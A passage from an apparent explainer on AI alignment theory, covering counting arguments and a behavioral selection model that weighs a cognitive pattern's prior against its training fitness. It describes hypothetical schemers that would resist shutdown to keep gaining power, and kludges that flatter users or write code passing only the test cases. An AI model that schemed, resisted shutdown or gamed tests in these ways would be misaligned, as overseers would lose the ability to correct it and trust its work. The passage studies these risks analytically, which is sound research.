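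Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions is invalid, but says his own arguments count parameter settings. Counting parameter settings is more promising, because there is some evidence that the share of settings that produce a function approximates the chance that training finds that function. But Hubinger and Turner agree that nobody understands the settings well enough to count them this way.

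### Selection and an unknown prior

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a *behavioral selection model* that does not treat all compatible goals alike. It considers *cognitive patterns*, which are parts of a model's computation that influence its actions. How much influence a pattern has after training depends on how well its actions did in training and on its *prior*, meaning how likely it was to arise before selection favored any pattern over another. A simple way to write this is

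influence after training ∝ prior × fitness in training

A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could all be the fittest:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim for reward, or for influence in deployment, as an end in itself.
- *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* combine many narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering users or writing code that handles only the test cases.

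A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge would all behave the same way in training, including cheating on tests when cheating is rewarded. They could behave differently when given the option to shut down. A schemer has a reason to resist if shutdown would end its chance of gaining power. A fitness-seeker that wants a high score on the current task would accept shutdown if that scored well. A kludge's response would depend on which of its habits the situation triggers, though according to the post, it is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those that worked in training.

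Suppose the priors are 90 percent for kludges, 9 percent for fitness-seekers and 1 percent for schemers. If all three are equally fit, these shares don't change, and the prediction for the shutdown choice depends entirely on priors that nobody has measured. But if each update multiplied the schemers' weight by 1.001 relative to the others, their weight would grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 updates, and they would outweigh kludges by more than 240 to 1. The model can make strong predictions when patterns differ even slightly in fitness, provided someone can measure the difference.

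The formula also assumes that training preserves the ratio between equally fit patterns. The natural policy gradient preserved it with two tied answers, but the plain gradient did not. With real networks, we would need to know the training dynamics as well as the prior.

Developers can learn something about the prior by testing the starting model, as they did to choose inoculation prompts. But according to the follow-up post, this predictive model leaves out important influences, above all an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which might be their main cause. The post also predicts that motivations will keep changing in deployment as AIs gain better memory, communicate with one another and continue to learn. An agent's response to shutdown could then depend on how long it had been in use.
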